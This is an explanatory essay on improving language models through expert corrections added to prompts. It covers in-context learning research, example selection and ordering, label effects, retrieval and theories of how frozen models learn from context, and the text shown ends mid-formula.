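# Learning from expert corrections in the prompt: what feedback loops can and cannot do without changing a model's weights

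## How a correction loop works and how it differs from continual learning

A correction loop is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. An expert checks the answers and corrects the wrong ones, and software adds the corrected cases to the model's later prompts. If this works, the model makes fewer mistakes as corrections accumulate. Continual learning is an older and more ambitious idea, in which a system keeps gaining competence from a stream of experience while retaining what it learned before. In the strict sense, that means changing the model itself. Correction loops are far easier to set up, so it matters how much of continual learning they can replace.

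### Weights, tokens and context

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers inside it (175 billion of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of text. After that they stay fixed, no matter how many questions people ask the deployed model. Changing them requires fine-tuning, which the *Glossary* in Claude Platform Docs, Anthropic's developer documentation, defines as further training of an already trained model.

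Models process text in tokens, short chunks of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Apart from its weights, everything a model can draw on while answering has to fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows* likens this to a "working memory" and gives its size as one million tokens for Anthropic's current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and 200,000 for older ones. Researchers who used GPT-3 in 2022 had a context window of 2,048 tokens.

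That growth lets a correction loop hold many more corrections. A 60-word correction takes about 80 tokens, so GPT-3's window had room for roughly 25 of them and nothing else, while a million-token window has room for 12,500. But a model may not make good use of a prompt that full. According to the same Anthropic page, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows.

If the weights never move, it may seem odd that a prompt can teach a model anything. But put a few solved cases in front of a question and the model will often answer it better. This is in-context learning, and Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give it a formal definition. The prompt contains a context

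C = {I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(xₖ, yₖ)}

where I is an optional instruction and each s(xᵢ, yᵢ) is an input written out together with its right answer, known as a few-shot example. For a new input x, the model gives every candidate answer y a score f(y, C, x), and the highest score wins. Swap in different examples and the scores shift, although f is still the same function. (Confusingly, "few-shot learning" has an older meaning in machine learning, where a small number of examples does change the weights.)

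### The loop

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) describes an early correction loop built around GPT-3. In one example, a user asks which word is similar to "good" and gets "wood", because the model interprets the question as being about sound. The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the system saves the explanation. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the explanation and adds it to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed".

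The general procedure goes like this:

1. A new case xₜ arrives, and software builds a prompt from the case and some items in the correction store, a record kept outside the model.
2. The model gives its answer yₜ.
3. An expert checks yₜ and writes a correction cₜ, which contains the right answer and sometimes a reason.
4. The software saves the correction in the store.
5. The next case arrives, and the prompt built for it can now include the new correction.

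In symbols:

yₜ = f(prompt(xₜ, selected items of Mₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ plus the record of (xₜ, yₜ, cₜ)

Here f is the model with its weights fixed, and M is the store. Only M changes, so any difference between the model's answers on the first day and the hundredth must come through the text of the prompt. The notation adapts a formula from *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for systems that improve from feedback. The paper's general version also lets a designer update the prompt template, the search method or the weights. The benchmark's feedback is less detailed than an expert's. It reports only whether an answer was right, because collecting the true answer every time can cost too much.

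In many loops, the expert reviews a whole batch of answers before the prompt changes. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) tries this on simulated air-conditioning faults and calls one round of evaluation, feedback and update a learning cycle.

An invented example shows what the model receives. A property firm wants a model to send tenants' repair reports to the right crew. The firm has a custom that no outsider would guess: the heating crew looks after everything attached to the boiler, even if the problem looks like a leak or an electrical fault. Before any corrections, the prompt for a new report reads:

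```
Choose the crew for this repair report:
plumbing, electrical or heating.

Report: The pump next to the boiler keeps tripping the fuse.
Crew:
```

"Electrical" would be a sensible answer, and wrong. Now suppose the model has already handled three other reports and misrouted each of them, and the firm's dispatcher has corrected all three. With those corrections added, the prompt becomes:

```
Choose the crew for this repair report:
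plumbing, electrical or heating.

Report: Water is dripping from the radiator in the hall.
Crew: heating

Report: The display on the boiler has gone dark.
Crew: heating

Report: The thermostat wires have come loose.
Crew: heating

Report: The pump next to the boiler keeps tripping the fuse.
Crew:
```

A model that picks up the pattern will answer "heating", but so will a model that just repeats the answer given in every example so far. The second model will also send the heating crew to a dripping kitchen tap. One right answer on the pump doesn't show whether the model has picked up the pattern, so the dispatcher would need to try the tap as well. Because a store filled only with the model's mistakes is a lopsided sample of the work, the dispatcher would probably also benefit from storing some cases that the model got right.

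### Choices in the design

The records above are clean pairs of input and right answer, with no sign that the model ever answered differently. A fuller record keeps the mistake:

```
Report: Water is dripping from the radiator in the hall.
Model's answer: plumbing
Correct answer: heating
Reason: the heating crew handles everything attached to the boiler.
```

Lee and colleagues used a version of this approach, putting the model's past predictions in the prompt next to the true labels. This could help because a mistake shows where the model's default goes wrong, and a stated reason gives the model a rule it would otherwise have to infer. But in-context learning works by analogy, so the model may also imitate a wrong answer in the prompt. Wu and colleagues suspected that wrong answers would distract a model even when labeled as wrong, so one of their methods saves only the answers that turned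 out to be correct.

Madaan and colleagues stored only the user's clarification of what the question meant, not the right or wrong answer. They reasoned that users who ask a question usually don't know the answer, but can still tell when the model has misread the question. This limitation mostly disappears when an expert gives the feedback. Even so, a clarification can apply to many similar cases, while a single right answer helps with them only if the model generalizes from it.

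The designer of the loop must also choose which corrections to show. The simplest policy is to include all of them until the window is full. Another is to keep only the latest few, which keeps the prompt short but drops older corrections even if they are useful. A third, retrieval, includes only the few stored corrections most similar to the new case. Typically, software converts each stored input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then picks the inputs whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case. Wu and colleagues placed 16 past cases in the prompt for most of their tasks, and 4 for two tasks where more might have overrun the window of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

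Madaan and colleagues state that retrieval assumes a fixed model makes similar errors on similar inputs, so the same feedback should fix them. But it is hard to decide which inputs are similar. Two of their test situations, filling in a false time sheet at work and telling one's parents from a party that one is studying, share almost no words, though both are cases of lying to authority. Ready-made search methods failed to connect such pairs, so the team trained a second model to match them. They also set a similarity threshold to keep irrelevant feedback out of the prompt. The repair firm could run into the same problem. A search for reports like "keeps tripping the fuse" may well return reports about fuse boxes and miss the one about the radiator.

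A loop can also turn its examples into a playbook, a written set of lessons that a person or model edits after each round. For the firm, one line might replace all three corrections: "Anything attached to the boiler goes to heating, including leaks and electrical faults." *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model in three roles. The first attempts the task, the second extracts lessons from the attempt, and the third turns those lessons into short entries. Ordinary software then merges the entries into the playbook, where each has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed.

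They edit entry by entry because a full rewrite can delete most of the notes. In one of their case studies, a model rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes. This is one run from 2025, when models were much weaker, so the numbers may not apply to current models. But any loop that lets a model summarize its own lessons carries some risk of this kind of loss.

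An advantage of written lessons is that people can edit them directly. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model several generations old by then, to turn 25 examples of business conversations into written criteria and descriptions of each category. Five annotators then edited the results. Editing worked better on the descriptions than on the criteria, probably because a small change to a criterion can introduce a contradiction or cause it to miss a borderline case.

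### Why people use correction loops

The most obvious reason to use a correction loop is that it requires no training. Madaan and colleagues considered retraining a model of GPT-3's size prohibitively expensive, and Dong and colleagues list the absence of training among the main attractions of in-context learning. The loop is also fast, since a correction that the dispatcher enters at ten o'clock can be in the prompt a minute later.

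Many users can correct a model only through the prompt, because they reach it through an API, which accepts prompts and returns answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Some providers offer fine-tuning, but they can withdraw it. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) carries a notice from May 2026 that the company is phasing out its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, existing active customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

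People can also read a correction store, which nobody can do with weights. If a correction is mistaken, someone can find it and delete it so that it doesn't appear in the next prompt. Zhang and colleagues add that different models can share the same context, so a firm that switches models can keep its corrections. But Madaan and colleagues point out that stored feedback may contain personal information, and that a malicious user could plant harmful instructions in it.

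They pictured their store as a buffer between rounds of retraining, which might be a week to several months apart, and did not expect it to replace training. The store would stop the model from repeating its mistakes in the meantime and supply data for the next version.

### What a substitute for continual learning has to do

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives the traditional definition of continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks without its performance on earlier ones collapsing and uses what it knows to help with new ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests continual learning in this strict sense. The researchers train a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then ask questions without supplying the facts, so anything the model has learned must be in its weights. For comparison, they give the original model, before this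 training, the relevant fact in its prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition, increasing competence as the world changes, and counts edits to a prompt or an external memory as updates alongside changes to weights.

Under the strict definition, a correction loop doesn't count as continual learning, however well it works, because it doesn't change the model's weights. But the repair firm wants fewer misrouted reports and has no reason to care where the lessons are stored. So it seems fairer to ask whether a loop delivers the results people want from continual learning, which gives three tests.

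The first is better answers on new cases. A loop that only fixes exact repeats of old mistakes is a lookup table, which the firm could build without a language model. A harder test is forward transfer, where updates made on earlier tasks improve performance on tasks not yet seen. The firm would see it if corrections about repair reports also helped the model sort contractors' invoices. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) observes that such transfer matters most when data on the new task is scarce, because plentiful data leaves little for past experience to add. Forward transfer is therefore important for correction loops, since expert corrections are nearly always scarce.

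The second test is whether the system retains old lessons. Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks after the system has been updated for later ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training causes a sharp loss by changing weights that the old tasks relied on. A correction loop can't forget in that way because it doesn't change the weights. It can still lose a lesson when the text drops out of a full context window, which *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) distinguishes from catastrophic forgetting, or when retrieval misses the right record. Even a lesson that is still in the prompt may stop working. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) studies prompts that contain several tasks in a row, and measures forgetting by how far the model's prediction on an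 early task moves when later tasks are added.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* has formulas that put numbers on both transfer and forgetting. Write acc(i, k) for the accuracy on task k after the system has been updated on the first i tasks, out of K in total. Then:

forward transfer = average of acc(k − 1, k) − acc(0, k), for k from 2 to K

backward transfer = average of acc(K, k) − acc(k, k), for k from 1 to K − 1

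Forward transfer compares the system's accuracy on a task just before it reaches that task with the original model's accuracy on the same task. Backward transfer compares the system's accuracy on a task at the end of the sequence with its accuracy right after it was updated on that task, and a negative value means forgetting. Neither formula depends on whether an update changed weights or text, so both measures apply to either kind of system.

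The third test is whether the system adjusts when the world changes. Concept drift is a change over time in the right answer to the same kind of input. Adjusting to it conflicts with retention, because the system has to give up something it learned correctly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* separates slow trends, where the best policy is to keep whatever holds true from year to year, from sudden changes of fact, where the system should update only the fact that changed. To test whether it does, the researchers score changed and unchanged facts separately.

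Suppose the repair firm hands thermostats over to the electricians in June. The old correction about loose thermostat wires is now wrong, but the ones about the radiator and the boiler display still hold. Someone can delete the outdated record in seconds if they remember it exists. Otherwise, the dispatcher's next correction will be stored alongside the old one, and a search for thermostat reports will return both.

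## What surveys of in-context learning establish

A correction loop can only be as good as the in-context learning it relies on, which researchers have studied since GPT-3 came out in 2020. Dong and colleagues wrote the broadest survey of this work, first posted at the end of 2022 and revised several times since. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews theories of why in-context learning works and experiments on what affects it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) covers more recent experiments, with a narrower focus on the examples in the prompt.

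The surveys agree that results depend a lot on the choice of examples in the prompt, their order and the model. Whether the examples need correct answers is still disputed, which matters to anyone paying an expert to supply them. There is also no settled explanation of why in-context learning works, as Mao, Liu and colleagues acknowledge in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*.

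### Choosing the examples

The most common way to choose examples is to retrieve the ones most similar to the input. Dong and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, using eight examples per prompt on five datasets. One alternative selects a diverse and representative set, and the other uses an information-theoretic score to pick the best combination of similar examples. The average score ranged from 34.9 to 54.4 across the methods on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but only from 70.5 to 71.5 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 2024.

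So the choice of method seems to matter much less on a better model on average, but it can still matter on individual tasks. With Llama 3, the diverse set beat the most similar examples by about four points at sorting news stories by topic, and lost by about six at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Schoch and Ji report that in other studies, too, whether similarity or diversity works better depends on the task. The repair firm from the previous section would have to try both on its own reports.

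### Order

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) follows earlier work in treating selection as the most critical factor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested that assumption. For each task they took ten different sets of examples, put each set into ten different orders, and measured accuracy for all 100 prompts. Then they calculated two averages:

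order sensitivity = the standard deviation across orders of the same set, averaged over the sets

selection sensitivity = the standard deviation across sets in the same order, averaged over the orders

Across 15 models, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25, so shuffling the examples made nearly as much difference as replacing them. With ten orders, a standard deviation of two points implies a gap of roughly six points between the best and the worst. That is much smaller than the effect in GPT-3, where earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that order alone could move accuracy by tens of points. Larger open models were somewhat steadier than small ones. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than to selection. Li and colleagues didn't test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

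Designers can search for a good order of examples. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on labeled practice cases achieved over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the best order for one set of math problems did no better than a random one on another set. This is a problem for a correction loop, where the examples keep changing. Ten examples have over 3.6 million possible orders, and with retrieval each new case can bring a different ten. Designers often use a simple rule instead, such as placing the example most similar to the new case last.

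The simplest loop would list corrections by date, but that order could also bias the model's answers. Schoch and Ji describe a recency bias, in which models favor answers that appear near the end of the prompt. This would help with the firm's thermostats, because the newest correction is the right one. For most other reports, it would give extra weight to whatever the dispatcher happened to correct last.

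They also describe a majority-label bias (a label is the answer attached to an example), where models favor the answer that appears most often. This is the worry about the prompt in which all three corrections said "heating". Balancing the answers is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Another remedy, calibration, measures the bias and divides it out:

chosen answer = the y with the highest p(y | x, C) / p(y | blank, C)

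Here p is the probability the model gives to answer y, C is the context with the examples, x is the new case, and "blank" is a meaningless input such as "N/A". In an invented example, after three "heating" corrections the model gives heating 60% on a blank report and the other two crews 20% each. On the dripping kitchen tap, it gives heating 45%, plumbing 40% and electrical 15%, so heating has the highest raw probability. Dividing these by the probabilities for the blank report gives scores of 0.75, 2.0 and 0.75, so the report goes to plumbing. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

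### Do the labels have to be right?

In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy dropped only slightly. If that held generally, an expert's corrections would be nearly useless. Zhou and colleagues contrasted this result with several later studies that found the opposite. One group of researchers argued that averaging over many datasets hides the ones where wrong labels greatly reduce accuracy, and that harder tasks are more sensitive to wrong labels. Another group flipped every label and found that large models followed the flipped labels so closely that they scored below random guessing, while smaller models mostly relied on the ordinary meaning of the label words. In late 2025, Schoch and Ji still listed the role of correct labels as an open question.

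Even correct examples can make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They then added a negation to some of the examples, so that a sentence praising a film became one declining to praise it, and changed the labels to keep them correct. When all 32 examples contained a negation, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east, reduced accuracy only mildly, so the larger drop probably didn't happen because the model lost track of the task. The model seems to have learned the reversal as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary sentences too.

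A correction store could easily end up like this, since the cases a model gets wrong are likely to be the unusual ones. A few ordinary examples prevent most of the damage. With 16 of the 32 examples edited, Llama 3.1 still scored 96.9%, and with 28 edited it scored 88.6%. This strengthens the case for storing some right answers alongside the corrections. The problem also shrinks with better models. The largest versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, both recent model families, were almost unaffected.

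### What the examples teach

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the puzzle about wrong labels. It splits the gain from examples into three parts. The label space is the set of allowed answers, and a model that replies "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative has gone outside it. The label format is the expected wording of those answers. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, which most people would call learning the task.

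To measure the parts, they ran each case with and without examples and tracked how the answer changed:

label space = (right answers gained by moving into the label space − right answers lost by moving out) / N

label format = the same count for answers that moved into or out of the expected wording, / N

discrimination = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / N

N is the number of cases, and the discrimination count includes only answers that were allowed and properly worded both times.

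In a hypothetical test of 100 reports at the repair firm, the model without corrections in the prompt answers 20 with something like "call a technician", which isn't one of the three crews. It answers another 10 with "the boiler people", which the software can't match to a crew. With corrections in the prompt, all 30 answers name a crew, and 21 of them are right. Among the other 70 reports, six wrong answers become right and five right ones become wrong. Accuracy rises by 22 points, but only one of those points comes from the model getting better at telling the crews' jobs apart.

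The real results were similar. The team tested two versions of GPT-3.5, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on nine classification datasets, with five randomly chosen examples per prompt. Label space and format improved on every dataset with every model, and together they accounted for a large part of the gain. Discrimination contributed least, and on every dataset its contribution was negative for at least one model, because the examples turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

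Next, the team replaced every label in the examples with a wrong one. Discrimination fell sharply, but the share of answers that newly came out in the allowed form barely changed, because an example with a wrong answer still shows the model what an answer looks like. Wrong labels can therefore leave overall accuracy nearly intact, since they damage only discrimination, the smallest of the three parts.

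Format matters for longer answers too. In a summarization test with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, five examples raised a standard score from 26.4 to 32.3. Rewriting the example summaries in more formal language, while keeping their meaning, lowered the score to 27.6 and removed most of the gain. The score is based on overlapping words, and the model had copied the formal style.

Schoch and Ji relay a suggestion from Min and colleagues that a model can pick up the label space and format from just a few examples, but needs much more data to learn which inputs go with which labels. If so, the first few corrections in a loop could produce a large improvement that owes little to the expert's judgment, which makes early gains the least trustworthy part of the loop's improvement curve.

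There are two fairly easy ways to check whether an improvement came from the expert. One is to start from a prompt that already lists the allowed answers. When Long and colleagues did this, the instruction alone worked about as well as the examples for every model except Llama 2, and adding examples to the instruction gave almost no further improvement. The other is to run the loop again with the corrections' answers scrambled, since any improvement that remains can't have come from the expert.

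These results apply only partly to expert corrections. Models can already recognize a positive film review, so random examples add little. But they have no advance information about a particular firm's practices, such as sending leaking radiators to the heating crew. Corrections that supply such information could improve discrimination much more than examples in a public benchmark do.

When the team retrieved similar examples instead of choosing them at random, discrimination rose substantially, while label space and format hardly changed. This is partly because similar cases tend to have the same right answer, and the models tended to follow the answers of similar examples. But when the team deliberately retrieved similar cases with a different answer, the models did worse than with random examples. The firm's radiator leak and a leaking kitchen tap would be such a pair.

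### Retrieval on newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old by now. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, ran a similar comparison on nine later models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Their task is also closer to expert correction. Each clinical text either is correct or contains one error planted by medically trained annotators. The model has to decide whether there is an error, find the sentence and rewrite it. The examples came from 2,189 texts with known answers, and all the prompts used the same basic instructions. GPT-4.1 had these results:

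| Examples in the prompt | Right about whether there is an error | Right about which sentence | Correct texts wrongly flagged | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 65.7% | 27.7% | 0.64 |
| Ten random | 71.2% | 67.0% | 24.4% | 0.63 |
| Ten retrieved | 72.9% | 70.4% | 21.1% | 0.67 |

When models decided whether a text had an error, most of the gain came from having examples at all, and retrieving relevant ones added only 1.7 points. Retrieval contributed more to finding the sentence with the error, adding 3.4 points to the 1.3 gained from random examples. This fits the finding that retrieval mainly helps a model tell cases apart. All nine models did better at both tasks with retrieved examples than with random ones, though for Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was under one point.

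With retrieved examples instead of random ones, GPT-5 gained more than five points at finding the sentence containing the error, but its correction score didn't rise (0.645 versus 0.647). This result is hard to interpret because the score measures similarity to a reference correction, so good corrections in different words may score badly. A practicing doctor who beat every model at spotting errors scored only 0.45.

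Overall, relevant examples still helped strong models by a few points in 2025. But the experiment tested only half of a correction loop, because the store of examples was complete before testing began and did not contain the models' own mistakes.

### The size and training of the model

Early on, in-context learning appeared only in very large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the original threshold at around 100 billion parameters (weights) and notes that it keeps falling. In a logic test by Qiu and colleagues, including eight solved puzzles in the prompt raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from 65.5% to 85.2%.

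Stronger models can gain less from examples. On the hardest puzzles in the same test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 58.3% without the examples and 75.0% with them, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 went from 87.3% to 85.9%. But examples can still help recent models, as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 improved from 82.0% to 87.1%.

Schoch and Ji warn that larger models can gain more from examples but are also more vulnerable to wrong labels. If a larger model is better at working out what its examples imply, even when they are wrong, this is compatible with the finding that large models cope better with odd but correct examples. In a correction loop, the expert's own errors would then do more harm as models improve.

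In-context learning depends on a model's training as well as its size. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which models could not learn new tasks from a prompt unless their training had covered enough different tasks. In another experiment, the ability emerged during training and then faded as training continued. Dong and colleagues recommend an extra round of training on many tasks with examples in the prompt, which improves in-context learning. This changes the weights, so most people who run a correction loop cannot do it.

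### From a fixed set to a stream

Zhou and colleagues formally define in-context learning using a finite set of examples, all sampled from a single distribution of inputs and answers. A stream of corrections differs from this, although it resembles the "continual exposure to demonstration examples" that they say in-context learning relies on. The model's own mistakes determine which cases enter the store, and the right answers can change along the way, as they did for the thermostats. Zhou and colleagues note that average scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave on new tasks when the data drift. They also caution that most findings about what affects in-context learning are correlations, since so many factors vary at once.

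Dong and colleagues' survey has even less on corrections that arrive over time, and no section on them. Its nearest topic is "knowledge updating", where carefully written examples replace an outdated or false fact, with higher success rates than methods that edit the weights. That is useful for a feedback loop, but it concerns replacing facts and doesn't show what happens as hundreds of corrections build up. One sentence in an appendix describes a system for extracting information from documents that repeatedly updates its examples, including the hard ones. The survey is good support for the claim that examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers, but very weak support for the claim that the answers will keep improving as an expert adds more.

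Lee and colleagues built a continual learning mechanism into their air-conditioning experiment, which used GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o. They write that the mechanism needs more work before it can adapt robustly as the equipment's behavior changes.

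## Theory of what a frozen model can learn from its prompt

When one model fails to learn from its prompt, it is hard to know whether a better one would succeed. Theory can help because a proof covers every model that meets its assumptions. But those assumptions usually describe models much simpler than the ones people use, so the results may not fully apply to real language models.

### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

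Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector (a list of numbers) that represents the current token. A small neural network then processes the result, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. The rest of the prompt affects this multiplication only by changing the attention layer's output.

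Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a change to W could have the same effect. Write x for the query, the token that the model is processing, and C for the context, such as a list of corrections. A(x) is the attention layer's output for the query alone, and A(C, x) is its output when the context is there too. The context therefore makes a difference of

dA = A(C, x) − A(x)

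Now delete the context and add this matrix to W:

ΔW = (W dA) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and |A(x)|² is the squared length of A(x). The block's output is exactly what it was with the context, which takes two lines to check:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + (W dA) (A(x)ᵀ A(x)) / |A(x)|²

= W A(x) + W dA = W A(C, x)

The second line follows because A(x)ᵀ A(x) equals |A(x)|², so the two cancel.

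For a numerical example, let A(x) = (2, 1), and suppose the context moves it to A(C, x) = (3, 3). Then dA = (1, 2) and |A(x)|² = 5. With the W below, W dA = (1, 3), and the formula gives:

```
W = | 1  0 |    ΔW = | 0.4  0.2 |    W + ΔW = | 1.4  0.2 |
    | 1  1 |         | 1.2  0.6 |             | 2.2  1.6 |
```

With the context, the original matrix turns (3, 3) into (3, 6). Without the context, the changed matrix turns (2, 1) into (2.8 + 0.2, 4.4 + 1.6), which is also (3, 6).

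But this ΔW works only for this query. Take a second query with A(x) = (1, 0), which the same context moves to (1, 1). The correct output is now (1, 2), but the changed matrix gives (1.4, 2.2). The second query needs its own ΔW, and so does every other token the model processes. The computer also never carries out any of these changes. W stays the same throughout, so the corrections have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one new W that applies to every later query.

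The formula needs A(x) to be nonzero, and this version covers only a single block without skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry a vector past a layer. Real transformers have many blocks and use skip connections. Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to these transformers by also changing each block's bias, a vector that the block adds to its output. In their test on a ten-layer transformer, the two ways of computing the output agreed to about 0.000001.

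This is just algebra, so it should hold for any large model built in the same way, but for the same reason it explains little about learning. The formula works for any context, including nonsense, and even for an untrained network with random weights. A mistaken correction therefore corresponds to a weight change just as a good one does.

To see whether the changes were useful, the team compared them with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The error fell in a similar way, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. However, all their experiments used small transformers trained on linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship between numbers), which is very different from a language model reading an expert's corrections.

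They also tried to make the change permanent by finding the single matrix that best approximated the ΔW matrices for a sample of queries. In a one-block transformer, this fixed matrix worked increasingly well on new queries as the sample grew to 100. If the same method worked in large models, which is speculation for now, a firm with access to a model's weights could turn its corrections into a lasting change without ordinary training.

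### In-context learning as gradient descent

Models normally learn by gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error on some examples. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that attention layers can do something equivalent while processing a prompt.

The simplest case is a model that predicts y = wx, starting from a weight w₀. One step of size η on the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) gives a new weight:

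w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) xᵢ

For a new case x, the prediction becomes:

w₁x = w₀x + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) (xᵢx)

The term w₀x is the answer the model would have given without examples. Each example adds the gap between the right answer and the model's own, multiplied by xᵢx, which measures how similar the example is to the new case. Attention likewise adds up contributions from earlier tokens according to similarity, so it can compute w₁x directly, without changing w₀.

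Suppose w₀ = 1, η = 0.1 and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule y = 3x. The errors are 2 and 4, so w₁ = 1 + 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. For x = 3, the prediction rises from 3 to 6, closer to the right answer of 9. If language models worked like this, corrections would be ideal to put in a prompt, since the formula uses the gap between the model's answer and the right one to update w.

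There is good evidence that small models can work this way. Transformers made only of attention layers learned this solution on their own when trained on simple regression tasks. The match with gradient descent is exact only with linear attention, which leaves out a normalizing step that standard transformers use.

The evidence is much weaker for real language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), which tested LLaMA and GPT models, summarizes the objections. Earlier studies trained their models specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The weights researchers built by hand to carry out gradient descent also had properties that real models' weights lack.

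The most damaging objection may be that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples. The sum in the formula above is the same in any order, but shuffling the examples changed accuracy in the 15 models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested. Gradient descent can also depend on order if it processes the examples one at a time, but apparently not in the same way as language models.

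*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) re-examined a study that had reported similarities between in-context learning and gradient descent in GPT models. It found problems with the study's measures and baselines, and only a weak correlation between the two processes. Dherin and colleagues caution that although they can write their weight changes as gradient steps, the same is true of any series of additions to a matrix, so the form alone does not prove that the model is doing gradient descent.

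Even in regression, gradient descent may be only one of several methods that transformers use. Zhou and colleagues describe work in which trained transformers matched gradient descent or other standard regression methods, depending on the transformers' depth and the noise in the data.

### In-context learning as working out the task

A different account starts from what a model does in training. To predict the next word of a document, it helps to know what kind of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model treats examples in a prompt the same way, as evidence about which task it faces. In symbols:

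p(y | C, x) = Σ p(y | task, x) p(task | C), summed over the possible tasks

p(task | C) is proportional to p(task) × the product of p(example | task) over the examples in C

The second line is Bayes' rule. It combines the prior, p(task), which is how plausible the task was before any examples, with how well the task explains the examples.

Suppose a model starts out 95% sure that the repair firm from earlier sends reports to crews by symptom, and gives 5% to the rule that everything attached to the boiler goes to heating. A correction then sends a leaking radiator to the heating crew. If such a correction has a 10% chance under the symptom rule and a 90% chance under the boiler rule, it multiplies the odds of the boiler rule by nine. The probability of the boiler rule rises to 32% after one such correction, 81% after two, and 97% after three.

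This would explain why a model can pick up a custom from only three examples. It also suggests a limit, because a task with a prior of zero stays at zero however many corrections the expert adds. On a strict reading, corrections can only help the model choose among tasks it could already do. That set of tasks may be large, though. This firm's custom probably appears in no training document, but it combines familiar ideas, and a model might give some probability to a huge number of such combinations.

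*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is how far the trained model falls short of an ideal Bayesian predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have about the task, and it shrinks as the context grows. Adding expert corrections therefore reduces the posterior variance, but that variance doesn't measure how well the trained model uses the corrections.

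Xie and colleagues proved their result for text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes, and tested it on small models and artificial data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

The strongest objection is that real language models break a rule that Bayesian learners have to follow. Imagine a learner that watches coin flips and initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. This is a uniform prior, and after h heads in n flips the learner expects heads next with probability

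(1 + h) / (2 + n)

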